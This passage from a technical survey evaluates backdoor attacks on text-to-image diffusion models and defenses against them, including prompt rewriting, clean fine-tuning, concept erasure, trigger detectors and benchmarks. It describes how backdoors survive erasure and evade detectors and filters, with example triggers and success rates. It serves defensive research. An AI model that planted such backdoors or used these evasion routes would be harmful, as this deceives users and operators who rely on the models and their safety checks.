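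*PEPPER*, by four of the same researchers, later retested the method against EvilEdit with the trigger "mb pen". FID rose from 12.1 without any defense to 85.1 with the method, and the attacker's picture still appeared for 63% of prompts when measured with CLIP, or 32% with GPT-4o. The researchers suspect that the method's spelling changes are to blame, since they can turn "cat" into "car" or "pen" into "pan".

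PEPPER, a newer method, uses a language model to rewrite the prompt in words that differ in meaning but describe something that looks the same. For example, "latte" might become "beige beverage". The language model also adds small details to make the prompt longer.

The first rule is necessary because a backdoor can extend to the trigger's synonyms. An EvilEdit model whose trigger is "beautiful cat" also draws a zebra for "pretty neko" ("neko" is Japanese for cat). Replacing words with synonyms, or asking a language model for a plain paraphrase, left the attack's success rate for the trigger "mb pen" at 99% to 100%. The earlier paper found that an attack moves the trigger away from words that were similar to it, so those words don't activate the backdoor. Both findings may be right, because the earlier paper studied Rickrolling and personalization, which change how the model represents the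 trigger's text, whereas EvilEdit changes the cross-attention layers.

The longer prompt should weaken the trigger because the cross-attention weights for each region of the image add up to 1. If M tokens share the attention equally, each gets

1/M

so the trigger's share falls from 20% to 5% when a prompt grows from 5 tokens to 20. But a trigger that dominates the prompt does not share equally, so this should work better against weak backdoors than strong ones.

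The next table gives percentage success rates with and without PEPPER, as judged by CLIP. CLIP's verdicts matched the majority of three human judges on 99% of 200 pictures. Short prompts resemble "a photo of" followed by the trigger, and long ones are MSCOCO captions.

| Attack and trigger | Short, before | Short, after | Long, before | Long, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, Odia letter | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
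| Rickrolling, Armenian letter | 100 | 0 | 67 | 0 |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 97 | 100 | 100 | 81 |
| VillanDiffusion, "sks" | 56 | 0 | 43 | 3 |
| VillanDiffusion, a V in brackets | 100 | 10 | 50 | 17 |
| Personalization, "beautiful car" | 100 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Personalization, a V in brackets | 100 | 1 | 21 | 0 |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 100 | 32 | 2 | 3 |
| EvilEdit, "mb pen" | 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

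The trigger "latte coffee" remains almost as effective, and "beautiful cat" still works for about a third of short prompts. Textual perturbation had cut the success rate of "latte coffee" to 28%, though on different captions. A misspelling may disable the trigger even though a careful description of a milky coffee does not.

The long prompts are a poor test for EvilEdit because it hardly worked on them even without a defense. In the printed examples, the trigger follows an unrelated caption, such as "beautiful cat" after a sentence about a person on a bed. Zhang and colleagues had measured a success rate of 75.75% for EvilEdit, so the 0% and 2% understate the attack's strength.

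PEPPER also changes pictures that were fine. FID rose by about 8 to 10 points on long prompts, such as from 23.4 to 31.8 on the Rickrolling models, and by more than 20 points on short prompts for both EvilEdit and personalization. *PEPPER* attributes this mostly to harmless differences in style, because a prompt like "a photo of beautiful car" leaves many details unspecified. That is plausible, but one rewritten version of this prompt describes "a stunning metallic chariot" on a city street, which some users will not want.

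PEPPER needs no access to the model's weights, and it worked about as well with Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, as with GPT-4.1, so users can run everything on their own computers. Adding UFID helps with the fixed pictures that PEPPER misses. With both defenses, GPT-4o found none of the attackers' images in the short-prompt tests, though CLIP still classified 30% of the images for "beautiful cat" as the attackers'. The tests did not include IBA, which rewording the prompt should usually disable, or SemBD, which might survive rewording.

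### Retraining on clean data

Rewriting the prompt does not remove a trigger that is somewhere else. ControlNet is an add-on that guides a text-to-image model with a second input, such as a sketch, an outline or a pose. Lapid and Dubin (2025), in *Losing Control*, poisoned ControlNets so that a small logo in the guiding image made the model produce a pornographic picture, whatever the prompt. When they poisoned 10 of the 1,000 images used to train each add-on, the attack worked 64% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset and the Stable Diffusion version. Poisoning more images did not always help. On faces with Stable Diffusion v2, the success rate fell from 98% to 74% when the number of poisoned images rose from 10 to 50. That drop is larger than chance would explain in a test of 100 images, so results may vary a lot between training runs.

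The obvious repair is clean fine-tuning, in which the user trains the add-on further on unpoisoned data. The first version of the ControlNet paper, from July 2025, includes no repair experiment, but the 2026 AAAI conference version proposes clean fine-tuning as a practical defense, according to Papernotes' *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion*.

Fine-tuning on clean examples may not remove the backdoor. None of these examples contains the logo, so the training loss does not penalize a wrong response to it. The backdoor weakens only if the training happens to overwrite the weights it uses. Longer or more aggressive training makes this more likely, but also makes the model more likely to forget other things.

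Wu and colleagues tried to repair their own poisoned model by fine-tuning it on 10 pictures of a cartoon car. The model learned to draw the car, but the prompt about cats still produced pictures with over 75% similarity to the caricature, compared with about 81% without fine-tuning. The fine-tuning had some effect but not nearly enough to repair the model, since even the clean model's cats and trucks are 60% similar on this kind of measure.

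However, this was a weak test of fine-tuning. A large, varied dataset would include many correctly captioned cats, which would contradict this backdoor. Such a dataset would not help in the same way against a rare trigger, because clean data would hardly ever contain that trigger. Fine-tuning therefore seems most promising against triggers that users would run into anyway.

A user who suspects a ControlNet is backdoored can remove the backdoor by deleting the add-on, because the attack leaves the main model unaltered. Lowering the ControlNet's weight also works. In tests with 50 poisoned images, the backdoor almost never activated at weights below 0.4, where 1.0 is full strength, though a lower weight also makes the model follow the sketch less closely. An output filter should work too. Lapid and Dubin counted an attack as successful only if a classifier gave the picture a pornography score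 above 0.7, so the same classifier with the same cutoff would have blocked every successful attack.

### Erasing what the attacker wants

Concept erasure retrains a model so that it can no longer draw a particular thing, such as nudity or a certain celebrity. It seems ideal for a user who doesn't know the trigger, because it requires only the name of the thing to erase.

T2IShield instead uses concept erasure to disable the trigger itself, once its search has found one. In *PEPPER*'s tests, 27% to 100% of short triggered prompts still produced the attacker's image after this step, depending on the attack. Chen and Zhu add that disabling one trigger does not reduce the drift among other prompts.

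Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2025) demonstrated in *Erased but Not Forgotten* that erasing the target fails for another reason. In their scenario, a company downloads a backdoored model, erases the unwanted concepts and deploys it. Anyone who knows the trigger can then get the erased content back. The company is the victim, and the person entering the trigger does so on purpose.

They tested three backdoors, which altered the text encoder, the cross-attention layers or the entire denoiser, against five erasure methods. In the celebrity tests, the trigger was a random string of eight letters, and a classifier that can recognize 2,300 celebrities identified who appeared in the pictures. Before erasure, the backdoored models produced recognizable celebrities almost as often as a clean model did. When a prompt named the target celebrity, the classifier recognized that person in an average of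 89.7% of pictures across the three backdoors, compared with 92.0% for the clean model. For unrelated celebrities, the figures were 94.5% and 94.8%.

After erasure, the backdoor in the entire denoiser restored the celebrity in 57% of pictures on average across the five methods, and in up to 82.5%. In the nudity tests, triggers produced up to 9 times as many exposed body parts, and the backdoor in the entire denoiser produced 2.9 times as many on average.

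Erasure targets the link between a name and a picture. One of the five methods steers the predicted noise away from the celebrity when the name is in the prompt, and another changes how the cross-attention layers respond to the name. The trigger has its own link to the same picture, which can survive both methods. Two of the methods also search for other inputs that still produce the concept and erase those. Grebe and colleagues report that backdoors can evade even erasure methods designed to be robust.

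### What a clean result permits a user to infer

If a user generates 300 pictures from varied prompts and finds nothing wrong in any of them, the user can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 100 similar prompts goes wrong, by the same calculation as for the 50 poisoned pairs in the clean-label study. This check helps against the attack on cats, which damages many prompts at once, but not against a trigger made of eight random letters, because upper- and lower-case letters form about 53 trillion such strings.

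| Clean result | Reasonable inference | Backdoors that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Many ordinary prompts give correct pictures, and FID is close to the original model's | Everyday requests are mostly safe | Rare triggers, and attacks that limit their side effects |
| Little drift across a large vocabulary | The text encoder probably has no backdoor aimed at a style | Some object targets, and anything in the denoiser or an add-on |
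| The text encoder is identical to a trusted copy | The text encoder has no backdoor | Anything in the other components |
| A rewritten prompt gives a correct picture | This request probably avoided any backdoor | All of them, since rewriting does not change the model |
| Pictures look normal after clean fine-tuning | The fine-tuning did little visible harm | The original backdoor |
| An erased concept no longer appears by name | The name no longer works | A trigger that leads to the same concept |

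Comparing every file with the original publisher's copy gives the strongest result. If all the files match, nobody altered the model on its way to the user, which rules out an attacker who spreads a doctored copy through a look-alike web address. The comparison has to include the program files, because a backdoor in a model's code, a type researchers studied in July 2026, acts when the program runs and can leave every weight unchanged.

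## How far the reported detection rates can be trusted

One paper can correctly report 99% detection and another 99% evasion for the same detector. In the invented example below, a detector flags every prompt with a suspicion score above 7. The scores in each group of prompts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Prompts | Average score | Flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 4.0 | 0.1 |
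| Triggered, older attack | 9.3 | 98.9 |
| Triggered, newer attack | 4.7 | 1.1 |

A detector can catch 99% of prompts when its developers test it on an older attack, yet miss 99% when a newer attack's developers test it on theirs. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, T2IShield's norm test showed nearly the same gap, flagging 96.75% of VillanDiffusion prompts but only 3% of IBA prompts.

The threshold of 7 works well for the older attack because the two groups of scores are far apart. Lowering it to 5 would catch 38% of the newer attack's prompts but also flag 16% of harmless ones. A defender who has seen only the older attack has no reason to accept so many false alarms.

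Setting the threshold from harmless prompts alone controls false alarms, but a detector has other settings too. Li, Liu and colleagues compared window lengths, denoising stages and combinations of measurements for NDDL using BadT2I, one of the five attacks in their main results. If they used these comparisons to choose their settings, the 99.0% accuracy on BadT2I partly reflects tuning on that attack. The effect was probably small, since accuracy on the other four attacks was 96.8% to 98.5%.

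### Who runs the test and what they count

Most detection rates come from the people who developed the detector. Guan and colleagues, who developed UFID, measured an AUC of 90% to 91% for it against Rickrolling with a hidden description. For the same detector and attack, Zhai et al. measured 72.9%, and Li, Liu and colleagues measured 61.7%. The gap could have arisen without cheating, because Guan and colleagues used models fine-tuned on faces or Pokémon pictures, and researchers usually know how to adjust their own method better than a rival's.

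Developers sometimes report lower accuracy for their own detector than other researchers do. Li, Liu and colleagues tested NaviT2I, a competitor of their own detector, on EvilEdit and measured a much higher accuracy than its developers, Zhai et al., had reported. The detector-attack table in the section on prompt-time detectors has similar gaps, so the choice of prompts and models probably affects the results at least as much as who runs the test.

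Researchers also count different prompts. For attacks that target a single object, Zhai et al. kept only the triggered prompts that activated the backdoor. Suppose a backdoor activates for 75% of triggered prompts, and a detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. Someone who counts only the successful prompts will report a detection rate of 95%, while someone who counts them all will report

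0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 5% = 72.5%

The first figure is more useful to a victim, who is harmed only when the backdoor activates. But it depends on who or what decides whether an image shows the attacker's target, and Lin and colleagues describe how much this varies. BadT2I trained three separate classifiers, one for each kind of target, while EvilEdit used a general image classifier. The clean-label paper from CVPR 2026 used human judges, and two judges can disagree widely about the same attack.

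An evasion rate is also hard to interpret without a false positive rate, because it depends on how readily the detector flags inputs. A detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, but it flags every harmless input too.

### When triggers are rare

Researchers usually test a detector on equal numbers of harmless and triggered prompts. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% is then 92.5% accurate, the average of 90% and 95%. In real use, nearly all prompts are harmless. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a million prompts give these results:

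| Prompts | Total | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 49,995 |

Only 90 of the 50,085 alarms are real, or about 0.18%. In general,

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of prompts with a trigger, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Accuracy hides the problem. The detector is about 95% accurate on these million prompts, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

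Counting the alarms would not tell the operator whether the model has a backdoor either. A million harmless prompts would cause 50,000 alarms on average, with a standard deviation of about 218, so the 85 or so alarms added by the 100 triggered prompts would be too few to distinguish from chance variation.

The operator could run a second test on flagged prompts. If it had the same error rates as the first test and its mistakes were independent, 81 real alarms and about 2,500 false ones would remain, so 3% of alarms would be real. But the two tests may well make the same mistakes. For half of the first test's alarms to be real, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.009%.

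Current tests are too small to confirm a false positive rate below 0.009%. Even if a detector flagged none of 1,000 harmless prompts, its true rate could be as high as 0.3%. The operator would need to test about 33,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms to be reasonably sure of the lower rate.

Li, Liu and colleagues report accuracy and AUC for NDDL but no false positive rate. An accuracy of 99.0% on 2,000 prompts means 20 errors. If all 20 were missed triggers, the false positive rate in the test was zero. If all 20 were false alarms, it was 2%. At that rate, if one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, only about 0.5% of flagged prompts would contain one. An operator needs the false positive rate to decide whether to block flagged prompts.

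The figure of one triggered prompt in 10,000 is only an assumption. A trigger made of everyday words could appear far more often, and if it appeared in one prompt in 100, about 15% of the first detector's alarms would be real. The acceptable rate of false alarms also depends on what happens to flagged prompts. Refusing 5% of harmless requests would annoy many customers, but an operator might accept that rate if flagged prompts were only reworded.

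### BackdoorDM

A shared benchmark can remove many of these differences by running all the methods on the same models and prompts, with the same judge. Lin and colleagues call BackdoorDM the first comprehensive benchmark of this kind for diffusion models. They released it in February 2025, revised it in July, and published it that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

It covers nine attacks. Some target models that generate images without a prompt, where the trigger is a pattern added to the starting noise.

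| Attack | Trigger is in | Target |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Noise | Fixed image |
| TrojDiff | Noise | Fixed image |
| InviBackdoor | Noise | Fixed image |
| VillanDiffusion | Noise or text | Fixed image |
| BiBadDiff | Text | Patch |
| BadT2I | Text | Patch, replaced object or style |
| Rickrolling | Text | Replaced object or style |
| Personalization | Text | Replaced object |
| EvilEdit | Text | Replaced object |

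Lin and colleagues also adapted BadT2I and EvilEdit to a fifth kind of target, in which the trigger adds an object and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. Such a backdoor could be used for covert advertising, and a user might not notice it.

The benchmark measures specificity (how well the trigger works), utility (how well the model still handles ordinary prompts) and efficiency (how much time and poisoned data an attack needs). Efficiency helps a defender judge who could carry out the attack.

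For most targets, GPT-4o judges the images by answering yes-or-no questions. In one example, the prompt describes a furry cat in an orange suitcase, and the trigger should turn the picture black and white. For a harmless prompt, GPT-4o answers five questions, such as whether there is a cat and whether the suitcase is orange. If four answers are yes, the picture scores 80%. For a triggered prompt, GPT-4o first answers whether the picture is black and white, and a yes counts as a successful attack. It then answers the questions about the rest of the scene, except the one about the orange color, which a black-and-white picture could not show.

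The judge has two advantages over a classifier with fixed labels. It can handle objects, styles and patches, and it measures how much of the user's request still appears in the image. These preservation scores led to one of the benchmark's most useful findings, that EvilEdit is much harder for a user to notice than Rickrolling, although EvilEdit succeeds less often.

GPT-4o can still be wrong, and its errors shift the success rate. If it recognized 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counted 5% of failed ones as successes, a true success rate of 60% would appear as

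0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 5% = 56%

Its accuracy probably varies with the target, as it did for the vision-language model Naseh and colleagues used. Having people check a few hundred pictures for each target would show how much to correct the figures.

BackdoorDM is less useful for comparing defenses. It includes only four, and two of them, TERD and Elijah, deal with triggers in the noise. The other two, for text-to-image models, are textual perturbation, which alters every prompt, and T2IShield, which the benchmark uses to remove a backdoor. So the benchmark does not measure how well a detector separates triggered prompts from harmless ones. BackdoorDM cites UFID but does not test it.

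In the February version's T2IShield results, the reported drops equal the full starting values, even for accuracy on clean prompts, which would mean the repaired models could no longer draw what users asked for. Either the repair ruined the models or the table has an error, and the paper does not explain which.

The benchmark compares Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 2.0 but includes no newer model, no content filter and no adaptive attack. The abstract of the NeurIPS version by Lin and colleagues still lists nine attacks and four defenses. The code is public, so other researchers could add IBA, SemBD and the detectors from 2025 and 2026.

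### Testing against an attacker who knows the defense

An adaptive attack tests whether a defense still works once its method is public. In a proper test, the attacker knows exactly what the detector measures and preferably its threshold too. The defender sets that threshold beforehand, using harmless prompts. The tester then tries several attacks, because one failure may only mean that the attack was weak.

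The tester should also report the detection rate with the attack success rate and the effect on ordinary prompts. An attack that evades the detector because its backdoor no longer works is not a problem for the defender. The most informative single figure is the share of triggered prompts that pass the detector and produce the attacker's image.

Several defenses have faced attacks designed to get around them, though the quality of the tests varies.

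| Defense | What the attacker changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, norm test | Attention maps stay varied (IBA) | Flagged 3% of triggered prompts |
| UFID | Output becomes more varied, on a model without prompts | Accuracy fell, but the attack soon failed too |
| NaviT2I | The trigger is a whole sentence | AUC fell from 97.0% to 89.7% |
| NaviT2I | The trigger is a writing style | The backdoor worked for only 28.5% of triggered prompts |
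| NaviT2I | Internal activity stays steady when a word is masked | Reportedly still effective |
| CLIP-similarity filter | Images mislead CLIP | Poison removed fell from 100% to 6% |
| Compressed copies for captioning | Image alterations survive compression | Mislabeled images rose from 0% to 89% |

NaviT2I's developers tested it in more varied ways than other developers tested their defenses, but none of their tests used a trigger based on sentence structure, like IBA's, or on the meaning of a whole scene, like SemBD's. In other researchers' main tests against these two attacks, NaviT2I did little better than guessing.

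Li, Liu and colleagues report no adaptive attack against NDDL. They do offer a theoretical argument for checking the whole generation instead of a single step. Let eₜ be the difference between a triggered and a harmless generation at step t, as NDDL summarizes them, and let δₜ be the disturbance that the backdoor adds at that step. Under a smoothness assumption,

‖eₜ₊₁‖ ≤ Lₜ‖eₜ‖ + ‖δₜ‖

where Lₜ limits how much the model's normal behavior can enlarge an existing difference. The formula shows that an early disturbance can carry over into later steps. But it is an upper limit, so it does not guarantee that the difference will be large enough to detect. If Lₜ were 0.9 at every step and the backdoor disturbed only one, no more than 21% of the disturbance would remain 15 steps later (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21).

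Their separate proof that a large enough disturbance must be detectable also has a weakness. It assumes that the prediction network is about as accurate on triggered generations as on harmless ones, the only kind it was trained on. Neither argument can replace a test in which the attacker tries to keep the disturbance small.

### From Stable Diffusion 1.x to newer models

Most of the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. Li, Liu and colleagues make the widest comparison across models, but they tested only Rickrolling on all three Stable Diffusion versions below. The figures are accuracy in percent.

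| Detector | SD v1.5 | SDXL | SD v3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 62.0 | 55.8 | 42.2 |
| T2IShield | 85.5 | 81.3 | |
| NaviT2I | 88.0 | 84.1 | 83.8 |
| STEDF | 96.2 | 96.5 | |
| NDDL | 98.2 | 97.3 | 91.2 |

The results change little between Stable Diffusion v1.5 and the larger SDXL, which both have a U-Net. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a transformer instead, NDDL's error rate rises from 1.8% to 8.8%. On PixArt-α, another transformer model, NDDL's accuracy was 92.3%, NaviT2I's 85.5% and UFID's 52.5%.

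For some attacks, detection accuracy can differ even between models with similar architectures. Against STEBA, moving from v1.5 to SDXL lowered NaviT2I's accuracy from 79.8% to 70.8% and STEDF's from 89.3% to 83.3%, while NDDL's rose slightly, from 96.8% to 97.2%. Changing the sampling rule had less effect. NDDL's accuracy against BadT2I stayed between 97.7% and 99.0% across four rules on v1.5.

A detector may need adjustments for a new model. NDDL's network has to be retrained for each architecture. On v3.5, Li, Liu and colleagues had to take the attention measurements from layers that process text and image together.

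The comparison does not include FLUX. FLUX uses a transformer, as do Stable Diffusion v3.5 and PixArt-α, so the results on those two models are a better guide to it than results on v1.5. They suggest the better white-box detectors would still work on FLUX but make more mistakes. An attack's success rate may also change, so a detection rate on FLUX would mean little until someone had shown that the backdoor works there.

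Closed commercial generators are harder still to assess. The company that runs one can apply any white-box detector, but outside researchers cannot read the model's internal activity or plant a known backdoor in it. They could send prompts and compare the resulting images, as UFID does, but UFID performed no better than guessing on either transformer model. The service may also rewrite prompts or block images, which would make the comparison even less reliable. Published results on open models are therefore weak evidence of how often an outsider would detect a backdoor in a closed one.

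### Commercial filters that change

A company can replace the model behind its image filter, redefine a category or change a default cutoff without renaming the service. Suppose a paper reports 0 flags among 50 images and, a year later, another team gets 5. The filter may have improved, the teams may have used different cutoffs, or the true rate may have been a few percent all along, which 0 of 50 does not rule out.

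Researchers can make such results easier to interpret by saving the images and the filter's raw scores as well as its decisions. They can also send the filter the same set of ordinary and prohibited pictures in every test, so that they can tell from a change in those scores that the filter has changed. Running an open filter such as Q16 on the saved images gives a second result that others can reproduce exactly if the researchers keep a copy of the program and its weights.

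Commercial judges have the same problem, because a future version of GPT-4o, or its replacement, could give the same backdoor a different success rate.

### What a sound evaluation would report

1. The name of the filter or detector, its version and the date of the test. "A commercial content filter" is not enough for anyone to repeat the experiment.
2. The threshold and how the researchers chose it, including whether they had seen triggered prompts from the attack they went on to test. For a content filter, this includes the rule that turns scores or labels into a decision to block.
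3. The false positive rate on ordinary material, with enough harmless items to support the claim. The researchers should also calculate what share of alarms would be real if triggers were rare.
4. The sample size and a confidence interval. If a filter flags 12 of 400 attacker images, the rate is 3.0%, with a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 5.2%. The number of separately backdoored models matters too. Detection rates can vary widely with the random seed, as T2IShield's did on SemBD, and no interval calculated from a single model would show that.
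5. The point in the pipeline where the filter ran: on training images, captions, prompts or finished pictures.
6. The result of an adaptive attack, including its success rate and its effect on ordinary prompts, with a description of what the attacker knew.
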